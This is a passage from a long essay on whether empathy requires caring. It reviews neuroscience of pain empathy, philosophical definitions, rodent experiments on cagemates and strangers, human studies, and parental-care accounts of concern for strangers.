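This reply counts against a default of that simple kind, but not against the possibility that people by default share whatever they believe the other person feels, and that hostility can prevent it. Lamm and colleagues' own interpretation is closer to that possibility than to Jacob's interpretation. When the needle went into a hand that could not feel it as pain, they found activity in regions associated with distinguishing oneself from others and with cognitive control, and they concluded that the volunteers had to overcome a strong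 tendency to respond. They gave everyone the same instruction and did not vary how much anyone cared, so the experiment is evidence about belief and imagination more than about caring.

The timing of brain responses gives slightly more support to the idea that empathy is a default response that can be inhibited. *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism* reports that electrical recordings from the scalp already differ between painful and harmless pictures 140 milliseconds after the picture appears. That leaves little time to consider whether the person deserves sympathy, although an attitude the viewer already held might act just as fast.

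The caring condition could still hold if the volunteers in Lamm and colleagues' study cared a little about the patients, as most people care a little about anyone in pain. But it would then require much less than a bond. The patients were strangers in photographs, with a made-up disease, and the volunteers had no history with them. In the earlier experiment, the volunteers had played a game with the fair player. The condition also risks becoming circular, because if the only sign that volunteers cared about a stranger is that they responded to the stranger's pain, no experiment could count against it.

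### What the scans measure

Michael and Fardo, in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*, doubt the assumption made so far that activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex is a sign of shared pain. They point out that loud sounds, strong but painless vibrations and sudden flashes produce overlapping activity in the same regions. The regions may therefore respond to anything salient, meaning anything that grabs attention because it might be a threat. A volunteer who takes the sufferer's perspective will find the needle salient, as the sufferer does, without necessarily feeling anything like pain.

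If Michael and Fardo are right, the men in the fairness experiment might have found the cheat's pain less salient. That seems an odd way to describe men who wanted revenge and whose reward regions responded when they got it, but the scans alone can't rule it out.

Michael and Fardo also criticize de Vignemont and Jacob's explanation of how a person knows that the pain they share is someone else's. On that account, the unpleasantness leads the person to expect pain somewhere in their own body, and when they find none, they take the other person's pain to be the cause of the unpleasantness. Michael and Fardo reply that the observer knew this from the start, having just seen the other person get hurt. They also see no evidence that contagion depends especially on the sensory side of pain, and they doubt that empathy leaves that side out. In one study they cite, eight-month-olds who touched their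 own body in the same place where someone else had been hurt were more likely than other babies to try to help a person in pain at sixteen months.

In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016), Krishnan, Woo and colleagues tested the idea of shared pain more directly. Because a single region can be active for many reasons, they looked at patterns of activity across the whole brain. They applied painful heat, at 46, 47 or 48 °C, to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers. They also showed the volunteers pictures of injuries to other people's hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies.

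A pattern of brain activity that earlier research had linked to physical pain distinguished the highest heat from the lowest in every volunteer, but it did not increase with the severity of the injuries in the pictures. Krishnan and colleagues then trained a computer to find a second pattern that predicted how much pain volunteers reported when looking at the pictures. In volunteers whose data they had left out of the training, this pattern distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest with 89 per cent accuracy for hands and 100 per cent for feet. It could not distinguish one level of heat from another. Seeing the injuries activated brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

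Participants were told to imagine the injuries in their own bodies, which should have made an overlap between the patterns more likely, so its absence is more striking. But some of the difference may arise because looking at a picture of a stranger's foot is very different from having a hot plate on one's own. However, the results were much the same when Krishnan and colleagues removed the main visual areas from the analysis.

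Other evidence suggests that responses to one's own pain and to other people's have something in common. Krishnan and colleagues mention a study in which giving people a placebo painkiller for their own pain also reduced their response to other people's pain. But Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, found no such reduction specific to bodily sensation when volunteers looked at realistic pictures. Some researchers have also found similar patterns of activity for both kinds of pain within smaller areas of the brain. Krishnan and colleagues object that these patterns also appear in response to disgust and unfairness, so they are not specific to pain.

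De Vignemont and Jacob could accept much of this, because they require only some similarity between the two states, and Jacob says that people share the unpleasantness. But if the scans detect only a general unpleasantness, they cannot distinguish someone who shares a person's pain from someone who feels sorry for them or finds the sight distressing. The men in the fairness experiment may just have felt less sorry for the cheat. That would show that sympathy depends on caring, which nobody disputes, but would leave open whether affective sharing does too.

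### Definitions without caring

Joel Smith thinks that empathy is a kind of knowledge rather than a particular mental process, so no brain scan could settle the matter. On his account, I empathize with you if I am consciously aware that you are, say, ashamed, I am consciously aware of what shame feels like, and on that basis I am aware of how you feel. I can learn that you are ashamed from your face, by inference or because you tell me, but I can know what shame feels like only if I have felt it or something close enough to it. Mirroring another's pain is then only one route to empathy, and findings about mirroring don't apply to empathy that people reach in other ways.

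Joel Smith's definition of empathy doesn't require caring, and he accepts that a torturer could empathize with his victim in order to hurt him more effectively. He suggests that people think otherwise because empathy's older name, "sympathy", now implies concern, and because empathy does tend to lead to concern in the right circumstances. His definition also makes empathy easy to extend to strangers. A man whose wife died ten years ago hears that a colleague's wife has died, remembers what it was like, and on this view empathizes with the colleague even if he feels little sadness now. Many people would say that he understands how his colleague feels, but would say he "shares" the feeling only if he feels it at the time. Smith's definition therefore loosens the link to present feeling that made affective sharing the disputed case.

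Joel Smith also rejects the causal condition, which requires that the other person's feeling cause the empathizer's. In one example, two people are waiting to receive electric shocks in a pain laboratory. An experimenter leads one of them into a soundproof room, and the other imagines what is happening there and comes to feel something similar. Smith calls this empathy, although no pain in the closed room causes the feeling outside it. Jacob replies that the person waiting may only be anticipating their own pain, which would be contagion, or may be mistaken if the equipment has failed. Both are possible, but neither reply covers the case in which the shocks are real and the person waiting is thinking of the other. The same problem arises for anyone who hears of a disaster and works out how the victims must feel, so a strict causal condition would exclude more empathy for distant strangers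 than for friends in the same room.

In 1998, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a definition of empathy that requires feeling the other person's emotion but does not mention caring about them. On their account, an observer empathizes with someone's emotion if the person has that emotion, the observer believes this, and the belief causes the observer to feel the emotion for them. De Vignemont and Jacob object that it is puzzling how a belief about pain could produce a painful experience. They also cite patients who can no longer feel fear or disgust and cannot recognize these emotions in faces, though they still understand the concepts. This suggests that feeling an emotion sometimes helps us form the belief that someone else has it. Both objections concern whether the belief causes the feeling, so adding caring to the definition would not weaken them.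 The word "for" may already imply some concern, however, since being sad for a friend normally means more than being sad because she is.

### Concern within the shared feeling

Simmons (2013), in *In Defense of the Moral Significance of Empathy*, gives a reason for linking empathy with caring that doesn't depend on brain scans. He argues that suffering includes disliking one's pain and wanting it to end, so a person who fully shares someone's suffering also wants that person's pain to end. Wanting this is a way of being concerned for them. He applies the same reasoning to the wish to stay alive or to be free. He concludes that nobody can fully share another person's concern for her own welfare and remain indifferent to that welfare.

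Simmons must account for people who seem to empathize without concern. Peter Goldie, another philosopher, writes that one can imagine someone's suffering and disregard it, and Michael Stocker mentions psychoanalysts and teachers, whose work may require them to understand the other person fully while keeping some distance. Simmons replies that these people understand the suffering but do not share it, just as he can understand how much a hunter wants to shoot a deer without sharing that desire. He says that when a viewer finds a famine report unbearable and turns off the television, the viewer's empathy and concern stop together.

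The difficulty is in the step from sharing a wish to being concerned. Someone in pain wants her own pain to end. If I took over that wish exactly as she has it, I would want my own discomfort to end, and I could achieve that by turning off the television. To be concerned for her, I have to want her pain to end. Simmons writes as if this followed from experiencing her purposes as she does, but it also requires me to keep in mind whose pain it is. A sadist may feel some of his victim's pain, know whose it is, and enjoy that. Simmons can correctly answer that the sadist has not shared the victim's wish for the pain to stop. But then "full" empathy includes concern because Simmons counts that wish as part of what one must share, and a sadist could still have most of what other philosophers call empathy.

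Simmons also argues the converse, that concern typically involves empathy. The philosopher Stephen Darwall had noted that we can feel sympathy for a deeply depressed person without sharing her sense of worthlessness. Simmons agrees, but says that we usually share her wish to be free of it. A small child who has lost both parents and is too young to understand is a harder case for his view, because the child has no concern about the loss for us to share. The psychologist Martin Hoffman describes our response as empathy with the child's "life condition", and Simmons finds this suggestion attractive. But he admits that if we can empathize only with feelings someone actually has, concern can occur without empathy.

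Simmons connects caring with empathy, as do de Vignemont and Jacob, but they differ on when the caring begins. For de Vignemont and Jacob, a person who does not already care about someone may never start to imagine that person's pain. On Simmons's account, the concern can begin with the shared feeling. The reader in Leeds, for example, may have opened her newspaper with no concern for the farmer or his country, and begun to care about him as she began to grieve with him.

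## How familiarity changes responses to another's pain, in animals and people

If concern can begin with a shared feeling, it matters whose feelings people share. The reader in Leeds might have stopped after a few lines about the farmer, but she would have read to the end if he had been her brother. Familiarity could make this difference by supplying something that empathy needs, such as affection or a detailed knowledge of how the other person behaves when hurt. Or it could remove something that blocks empathy, such as the stress of being near a stranger. If stress is the only obstacle, people could share a stranger's pain without any bond once they were calm.

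### The perception-action model

In *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002), the psychologist Stephanie Preston and de Waal proposed the perception-action model. They argue that attending to someone's state automatically activates our own representation of that state, which we have built up partly by being in it ourselves. This prepares or sets off the bodily responses that belong to the state, unless something inhibits them. Someone who gets migraines may feel her forehead tighten when she sees a colleague shading his eyes from the window, before she has thought about what is wrong with him.

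We respond more strongly to the pain of someone familiar or similar to us, because we have a richer representation to activate. A woman who has often seen her husband ill knows that he goes quiet when he is in pain, so his silence at dinner may be enough to affect her, while a guest notices nothing. Hume also thought that acquaintance and resemblance strengthen sympathy, but he explained this by saying that they make our ideas of other people's feelings livelier.

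On this account, familiarity supplies experience of the other person rather than affection. A prison officer who has watched the same inmate for ten years has plenty of this experience but may have no bond with him.

The words "unless something inhibits them" also allow for a block, and de Waal described one in his comment on Batson's essay for the National Humanities Center. He called identification with the other the "portal" to empathy, which is always open for a spouse, a child or a friend, only slightly ajar for more distant people, and firmly closed for some. He thinks empathy is automatic but filtered, and he gave mice as an example.

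### Mice in pain beside cagemates and strangers

In *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*, Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006) injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which gives them stomach cramps and makes them writhe. Each mouse sat in a clear cylinder, alone or with another mouse of the same sex, and the researchers injected one or both. When both were in pain, cagemates writhed more than mice tested alone, but strangers did not. The effect did not depend on close kinship. It took two to three weeks of living together to develop, and it disappeared when an opaque barrier stopped the mice from seeing each other.

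The cagemates might simply have copied each other's movements, so Langford and colleagues also measured how quickly mice pulled away from a hot beam. Uninjected mice that watched a cagemate writhe became more sensitive to the heat, by about as much as injected mice did. A companion could also lower a mouse's pain. Mice given a high dose of formalin, an irritant, licked the sore spot less when their cagemate had received only a low dose. Neither effect occurred between strangers.

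Strangers' bouts of writhing still coincided more often than chance would predict, though less often than cagemates' did. Males in pain also writhed less beside an uninjected stranger than they did alone, which Langford and colleagues attributed to distraction or to pain relief caused by stress.

They also saw signs of greater stress in pairs of strangers. Because cagemates showed more pain despite being calmer, the researchers concluded that stress was unlikely to explain the cagemates' response. But stress could still explain why strangers did not respond the same way. Martin, Hathaway and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Social Stress Elicits Emotional Contagion of Pain* (2015) by giving mice metyrapone, a drug that stops the body from making the stress hormone corticosterone. Strangers on metyrapone then increased each other's pain behaviour as much as cagemates did, according to *Bridging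 the Translational Divide in Pain Research* (Cho, Deol and Martin, 2021), a later review that Martin co-wrote.

The drug result is the best evidence that familiarity removes a block, because the drug takes effect within an hour, too quickly for two mice to form a tie. The cagemate effect alone fits either explanation, since it takes two to three weeks to develop, and in that time a tie could form or wariness could fade.

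### Does the stranger feel less, or hide more?

Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues (2020), in *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, replicated both results in larger groups. They tested 39 mice beside cagemates, 40 beside strangers and 45 alone, and only those beside cagemates writhed more than the mice tested alone. Metyrapone made strangers respond to each other's pain.

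The researchers then looked for where in the brain the hormone corticosterone acts. In the prelimbic cortex, a region near the front, its receptors were more active in strangers than in cagemates. When the researchers blocked these receptors, strangers increased each other's writhing even though they had no shared history, while mice on their own behaved as before. When they infused corticosterone into the same region in cagemates, the mice no longer increased each other's writhing, despite their shared history. The groups in these last experiments had only six to nine mice each, but the results fit together well.

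Lidhar and colleagues, however, found no more corticosterone in the blood of strangers than in that of cagemates, so it is too simple to say that strangers are more stressed. They also write that only male strangers fail to catch each other's pain. They suspect that the males expect a fight, since females that live in laboratory groups rarely attack each other. If the researchers are right, the block is a fairly specific response to a possible rival.

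A mouse that expects a fight also has a reason to hide its pain. After testing the pairs, Lidhar and colleagues placed each mouse alone on a hot surface for 45 seconds. Mice that had just been with a stranger spent more time licking their paws, guarding them and trying to escape than mice that had been with a cagemate, and metyrapone prevented this. They conclude that a stranger's presence suppresses visible signs of pain. But if mice hide their pain from strangers, how much they writhe is a poor measure of how much they share another mouse's pain. Metyrapone may have stopped the mice from hiding pain rather than made them share it.

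The cagemate effect has appeared again with formalin. In *Altered nociceptive behavior and emotional contagion of pain in mouse models*, researchers from the same group found it in ordinary mice but not in two strains that they use as models of autism, which also showed less interest in other mice. Other laboratories have had different results:

- *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved* reports the opposite effect in a similar set-up. Mice showed less pain behaviour when both members of a pair had received formalin than when only one had.
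- *Empathic behavior according to the state of others in mice* reports that mice spent as much time near a treated stranger as near a treated cagemate. But the time they spent also did not differ reliably between animals in pain and animals that had received harmless salt water, so the test may not have measured a response to pain at all.
- Le Moëne and Larsson (2024), in *Social Avoidance of Mice in Pain in Naturalistic Conditions*, found that mice in a more natural enclosure avoided others in pain. They also point out that the company of a healthy mouse eases pain, and that a familiar companion does so best.

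A familiar companion makes a mouse's pain worse or better depending on the companion's state, as we would expect if mice respond more to animals they know.

### Rats that free strangers

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learn, without training, to open the door of a small plastic tube in which a cagemate is trapped. The door opens only from outside. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues tested whether rats would also free rats they did not know.

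The free rat was always a white male, and the trapped rat was either white or from a black-and-white strain. Each free rat spent an hour a day with a trapped rat for 12 days, and those in the stranger groups met a different stranger each day. The researchers counted a rat as an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

| Free white rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
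|---|---|---|
| Lives with a white rat | That cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lives with a white rat | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Lives with a black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Has never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Once lived with a black-and-white rat for about two weeks | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up from birth with black-and-white rats | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
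| Grew up from birth with black-and-white rats | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

Whether a rat freed a trapped rat depended on whether it had lived with a member of the trapped rat's strain. It did not need to know the trapped rat itself, since rats freed white strangers as readily as white cagemates. Being of the same strain did not matter by itself, since rats that had grown up with another strain mostly left their own kind trapped. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues did not foster any rats within their own strain, so they could not tell whether the anxiety came from fostering or from being raised by another strain.

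Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats form emotional bonds by living together, and that these bonds lead them to help other rats of their cagemate's strain. If so, the helper needs a bond with some rat, but not necessarily with the one it helps. But two weeks with a black-and-white cagemate might instead teach a white rat that such animals are harmless. Rats that never learned to open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out, which fits this explanation. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reply that rats facing an unfamiliar strain were no more anxious in an open arena and gave no more alarm calls. However, the arena test came before the experiment, so it measured the rats' general temperament rather than their wariness of the trapped rat.

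Reducing an animal's anxiety may make it less likely to help. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal and others, 2016) reports that rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, mostly failed to free a trapped rat, though they still opened a container of chocolate. A rat may need to be somewhat upset by another's distress before it will help. So although fear of a stranger could prevent a rat from responding, stress caused by the stranger's distress could be part of the response.

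It is also uncertain why rats open the door. They may want to end the other rat's distress, or they may want company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door and then found that they opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than when the tube was empty. The rats were therefore not opening the door only for its own sake, but a wish for company would produce the same result. In one version of the 2011 experiment, rats kept opening the door even though the freed rat came out into a separate space, but researchers still disagree about their motive.

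*In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviews 80 studies in which rats or mice could cooperate, share or help. Many of the studies did not describe how the animals were housed, a serious omission because housing determines which animals know each other. Charron and colleagues also mention evidence that adolescent rats help members of unfamiliar groups as well as their own, while adults tend to help only their own. This would be surprising if rats had to learn to feel for a group before they could help its members, and easier to understand if rats become warier as they mature.

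### Voles that console

The best evidence that familiarity changes how animals respond to another's distress comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett and colleagues (2016) separated two voles and gave one of them mild electric shocks. When the two were reunited, the unshocked vole groomed the other more than it did after a separation without shocks. Voles did this for mates, siblings and other cagemates, but not for strangers. Voles that could see a distressed cagemate but not touch it also froze when the cagemate froze, and their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rose with the cagemate's.

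The consoling depended on oxytocin, a hormone that helps voles form pair bonds. When Burkett and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, observers no longer groomed distressed partners more than unstressed ones. This shows that consoling needs oxytocin to act in that region, but not that attachment provides the oxytocin. A stranger's presence might instead prevent oxytocin from acting there, which would also explain why voles console only those they are attached to. One way to test this would be to give voles metyrapone, which blocks the production of stress hormones, before they meet a distressed stranger.

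Cho and colleagues report that in experiments by Martin's group, an oxytocin nasal spray did not make human strangers respond more to each other's pain, and that in the group's unpublished experiments, drugs that block oxytocin did not stop mice from responding to cagemates' pain. Consoling another animal and coming to share its pain may depend on different mechanisms.

### What rodents can show about people

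Experimenters can foster newborn rats with another strain or infuse a hormone into a chosen part of a mouse's brain, which lets them separate causes that always occur together in human friendships. But they cannot ask an animal whether it knows whose pain it is. A mouse that writhes more beside a writhing cagemate is much like the sister in the vaccination example, whose own shoulder tensed. The Scientist reported at the time that Jeffrey Mogil, the senior researcher on the 2006 experiment, called the mouse response emotional contagion. Langford and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily indicate sympathy, altruism or any conscious idea of the other's state.

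These experiments show that familiarity can change an animal's response for reasons that have little to do with attachment to the particular animal in pain. Whether the same is true of people would have to be tested in people. Some mice responded only to cagemates, but this does not show that people can share pain only with those they know. Mice given metyrapone responded to strangers, but this does not show that calm people feel concern for strangers.

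### Friends and strangers in cold water

Martin and colleagues ran a version of the mouse experiment with students. Each student held a hand in painfully cold water for 30 seconds and rated how intense and how unpleasant the pain was, once alone and once beside another student doing the same. Friends reported more pain together than strangers did. The researchers then tested pairs of strangers who had taken either metyrapone or a placebo an hour earlier. Those who took metyrapone reported more pain, grimaced more and rubbed their hands more.

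In another version, strangers played the video game *Rock Band* together briefly before the test. This also increased the pain they reported, but playing it alone did not. The game might have started a friendship or made the strangers less nervous, and the results fit either explanation. Reduced nervousness is plausible because metyrapone had a similar effect without any game. Live Science reports that strangers also had higher levels of cortisol, the human counterpart of corticosterone.

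Martin said in University of Toronto Mississauga's *In praise of bonding* that people who are even slightly stressed by a stranger will not have empathy towards that person. This goes well beyond his evidence, because the students rated their own pain and did not say how they felt about the other student. Someone trying to look brave in front of a stranger would also report less pain, and people may do this less with a friend, or with a stranger after a silly game. Hidden pain is again a problem here, though researchers could ask people whether they were hiding it.

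For *Reinterpreting the empathy–altruism relationship* (1997), the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative in need, for example after losing their home, and to report how they felt. The closer the relationship, the more empathic concern and "oneness", or sense of overlap between themselves and the other person, the students reported. Cialdini and colleagues think oneness explains the willingness to help better than concern does. The students were responding to imagined events, and they may partly have reported what they thought they ought to feel for a relative.

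In brain-imaging studies, people also respond differently to a loved one's or friend's pain than to a stranger's. In *Love hurts* (2010), Cheng and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of hands and feet in painful situations and asked them to imagine that the limbs were their own, a loved one's or a stranger's. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex responded more strongly when volunteers imagined a loved one than when they imagined a stranger. Imagining a stranger increased activity in a region that helps people distinguish themselves from others. Meyer and colleagues (2013) had volunteers watch a friend or a stranger being left out of a ball-tossing game. A friend's exclusion activated regions that also respond to one's own distress, while a stranger's activated regions that people use to think about other minds.

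These results fit Preston and de Waal's model reasonably well. They suggest that people respond to a friend's trouble partly as they would to their own, but work out what a stranger is going through from the situation. The results cannot show which part of friendship is responsible, because the volunteers knew their friends better, liked them more and were more at ease with them.

### After help from an out-group member

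In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein and colleagues (2016) changed volunteers' experience of other people during the experiment instead of relying on existing friendships. The volunteers were Swiss men, and the people they encountered were either Swiss or of Balkan descent, a group that often meets prejudice in Switzerland. The volunteers expected painful shocks, and another person could give up money to spare them. This helper came from the volunteer's own group in some cases and from the out-group in others. The researchers scanned the volunteers' brains as they watched members of both groups in pain.

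Before receiving any help, volunteers showed a weaker response in the anterior insula to the pain of out-group members. After an out-group member had helped them a few times, this response increased, even for a different out-group member who had not helped them. The effect of experience with one individual extended to others of the same group, as it did in white rats that had lived with one black-and-white rat.

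Hein and colleagues explain this as learning from surprise. The more the help differed from what a volunteer expected, the stronger the signal in his insula, and a stronger signal predicted a larger increase in his later response to the out-group. He also came to feel more positively towards the out-group member. The surprise suggests that the help removed a block on the volunteers' response, since they had to give up a low expectation. Their warmer feelings suggest that it may also have created goodwill. In either case, the person whose pain they later responded to was new to them, so a bond with him cannot explain the response. As with the earlier scans, though, a stronger insula response might mean only that the volunteers had begun to pay more attention to him.

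### Donors who give a kidney to a stranger

Each year a small number of living people donate a kidney to someone they have never met. Donors undergo major surgery with a small risk of death, take weeks to recover, and often do not know who will receive the kidney.

In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 similar people who had not. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a structure that helps people recognize and respond to fear, and it was more active when they saw frightened faces. The same research group later scanned 25 donors and 27 other people as they received painful pressure and as they watched a stranger receive it. In *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018), Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues report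 that responses to one's own pain and to the stranger's overlapped more in the donors' anterior insula than in the other participants'. In people who aren't such donors, this kind of overlap is usually clearest for those they love.

The donors are strong evidence that people can make a large sacrifice for someone they have no bond with. It is less certain that empathy made them do it. Some may have donated on principle, reasoning that a stranger needed the kidney more than they did, which doesn't require much feeling. The brain scans also took place after the donations, so donating might have changed how the donors respond to strangers, though it is unlikely to have enlarged the amygdala. Scans of volunteers before their operations would show whether they already responded differently.

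## Parental care and early attachment as sources of concern for strangers

The kidney donors had no bond with the people who received their kidneys. But somebody had looked after each donor as a baby, and all the donors descend from parents who looked after helpless young. Someone who thinks empathy requires a bond can therefore accept that people feel concern for strangers and still argue that this concern comes from bonds with somebody else. Those bonds might have produced it during the evolution of the species or during each person's childhood, and the evidence for these two explanations is very different.

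### From offspring to other people

In his National Humanities Center essay, Batson traces concern for others to the way human parents look after children, an evolutionary proposal he calls "generalized parental nurturance". He doubts that the usual explanations of helping, including kin selection (helping relatives spreads shared genes) and reciprocal altruism (the favour is returned later), can account for concern whose final goal is another's welfare. A parent has to work out what a child needs now and will need next year, so human care depends more on judgement and tender feeling than on fixed reactions to a few signals. Once people could recognize need in this way, they could recognize it in someone else's child, an adult or a dog.

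In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), Preston, who proposed the perception-action model with de Waal, starts from the fact that a mother rat fetches pups that have strayed from the nest, including pups that are not hers. Preston argues that the human urge to rush to someone's aid has the same origin. The urge should therefore be strongest when the victim is helpless and distressed and immediately needs help that the onlooker knows how to give. Pulling a toddler out of a pond fits this description much better than donating a kidney, which takes months of tests and planning.

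Parental care does not always involve a bond with a particular individual, so even if concern for strangers evolved from parental care, it may not have evolved from bonds. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of its birth and then butts other lambs away, whereas a rat accepts almost any pup. Human concern began with ties to individuals if it grew out of care like the ewe's, but as a response to any young animal in need if it grew out of care like the rat's. Human parents form bonds with their own children, but most adults also find it hard to ignore an unfamiliar baby crying on a train.

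In *Mothers and Others*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2009) argues that human children grow so slowly and need so much food that mothers could not have raised them alone. Grandmothers, fathers, older siblings and others, whom biologists call alloparents, helped. Other great ape mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. A human baby who depended on several people had more to gain from noticing who was willing to help and winning them over, and Hrdy thinks this favoured babies who took an interest in what others felt and intended.

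Hrdy's account explains understanding of others better than concern for them. A baby can read his aunt's mood to get her to pick him up without caring how she feels. Batson cites Hrdy because her account also implies that our ancestors regularly looked after children who were not their own, which supports his argument. Most of these children were probably relatives or neighbours, however, so shared child-rearing extends care some way beyond parents but not to strangers on the other side of the world.

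In a comment under Batson's essay, De Waal called the parental origin very plausible but raised a related difficulty. A mechanism for looking after offspring would spread to unrelated adults only if this brought some survival advantage, so kinship and reciprocity are still needed to explain it. Batson accepted the weaker claim that natural selection must not have worked strongly against the wider response. If our ancestors seldom met strangers, or could seldom do much for them, feeling concern for strangers may have reduced their own chances of survival very little. The psychologist Paul van Lange suggested that concern might also have evolved because groups whose members helped one another survived better. Batson thought that loyalty and the exchange of favours were more likely to have held groups together. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence to decide between these explanations.

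### The four Kaylas

Batson, David Lishner, Cook and Sawyer tested one prediction of the parental account in *Similarity and Nurturance* (2005). If concern for strangers derives from parental care, people should feel most for strangers who are like children, whereas if it comes from seeing themselves in strangers, they should feel most for those who are like themselves.

The researchers asked undergraduate women at the University of Kansas to read a pilot article for a new university newspaper feature on students' volunteer work. In the article, a female student described helping Kayla with exercises after Kayla badly broke her leg. The versions differed only in whether Kayla was a student, a child, a dog or a puppy. The women then rated how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much empathic concern they felt for her, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

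| Kayla in the article | Average empathic concern |
|---|---|
| A 20-year-old student | 4.25 |
| A 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| A 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| A 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The women rated the student as more similar to themselves than the child was, and far more similar than either dog. Yet they felt significantly less concern for the student than for the other three. People evidently do not need to see a stranger as like themselves to feel concern for her, and a strong resemblance doesn't guarantee more concern than a weak one. Similarity could still have some effect, since the child's age may have outweighed the student's resemblance to the reader. To isolate similarity, one would have to compare two three-year-olds, only one of whom came from the reader's own town.

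The evidence for parental care is weaker. If parental care explains concern for strangers, a puppy should have received more concern than a grown dog because it is more like a baby. It received slightly less, though the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Batson guesses that some readers thought a puppy would miss its home less or recover more easily, but he admits he came up with this explanation afterwards.

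The philosopher Heidi Maibom suggested in the comments that the student received the least concern because students can look after themselves. Batson replied that the women had also rated how much Kayla needed help, and that these ratings ranged only from 7.06 to 7.38 on a nine-point scale. He added that current need differs from vulnerability to future need. A child asleep in bed currently needs nothing, but people still feel tender towards her, while they feel little for a healthy adult until something goes wrong. Lishner found support for this distinction in four further experiments.

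This reply answers Maibom, but it makes vulnerability what matters, and people can be vulnerable without resembling anyone's offspring. The experiment needed a fifth version of Kayla, perhaps an 85-year-old widow living alone. If readers had felt as much for her as for the child, vulnerability would explain the results without reference to parental care. The study was also small, with statistics that imply about 64 readers, and all the readers were women. Batson reports that women sometimes say they feel more concern than men do, but he has never found that the concern motivates the sexes differently.

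None of the readers had met any of the Kaylas. Even the student, who came last, scored just above the middle of the scale.

### Feeling as the other feels

De Waal and Batson agree that parental care is important, but they disagree about what evolved from it. For de Waal, the "portal" to empathy is identification, which makes the other's situation partly one's own. He therefore thinks it is hard, and not very important, to say whether empathy is directed at oneself or at the other. His example was the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He recalled that Swedes had given very generously, and presumed they did so because so many Swedes had been on holiday in the region. That gave people at home a reason to identify with the victims, including those of other nationalities.

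Identification in this sense is not a bond, because most of the Swedish donors had never met any of the victims. De Waal's example also has a simpler explanation. Swedish newspapers must have covered the disaster in great detail, and detail may move readers whether or not they identify with anyone.

Batson accepts that people sometimes reach concern by projecting themselves into another's situation, but denies that they must. One of his reasons was that people can feel concern for an accident victim who is unconscious. Another was an experiment in which Lishner showed people a video of a baby either laughing or crying. He told some viewers that the baby was healthy and others that it had a painless but fatal heart condition. Viewers' sympathy depended on the diagnosis, not on whether the baby laughed or cried. Viewers who merely shared the laughing baby's feelings would have been cheerful.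 Lishner also mentioned that when sudden harmless noises frighten his two-year-old, he feels concern for the child but no fear.

De Waal could accept all of this and still be right about how the capacity arose. He pictures empathy as a Russian doll, with automatic sharing of feeling at the core and concern in an outer layer. An adult may be able to feel concern for a laughing baby only because she began, much earlier in life, by sharing other people's distress automatically. The psychologist Carolyn Zahn-Waxler defended a similar view in the same discussion. She wrote that newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and that over the first two years this reflex gives way to more controlled concern and deliberate attempts to help, though traces of it remain. Batson replied that he was questioning the established view, and that distress and concern may develop separately.

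### The first two years

In *Empathy Development from 8 to 16 Months* (2011), Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler observed 37 infants' reactions to their mother's distress and to another baby's. At eight and ten months, some infants showed modest signs of concern, such as a worried expression, and seemed to be trying to find out what was wrong. Few became upset themselves. This fits Batson's account better than the older view that babies of that age mostly respond with distress of their own. Attempts to help were rare before the first birthday and became common in the second year.

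Babies usually begin to prefer one or two carers in the second half of their first year. These first clear bonds appear at about the same time as concern for others, so the timing can't show that either depends on the other.

In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (2008), Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues observed 409 pairs of twins between the ages of 14 and 36 months while their mother, and separately an unfamiliar examiner, pretended to be in pain. The children's concern increased over this period, and those who showed more concern for their mother tended to show more for the examiner too. This suggests a general disposition toward concern that extends to people the child hardly knows.

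*Development of Empathy in Girls During the Second Year of Life* (2002), by Van der Mark, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, reports that between 16 and 22 months, girls' concern for their mother increased while their concern for a stranger decreased. It is more likely that the girls became warier than that they lost the capacity for concern, since they showed more of it to their mother, and at 22 months the more fearful girls showed less concern for the stranger. As with the mice that responded to strangers once a drug had lowered their stress hormones, fear may have hidden or blocked a response the girls could have given. Girls with a less secure tie to their mother also showed less concern for the stranger, so the bond with the mother may matter even when someone else is hurt.

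### Security and concern

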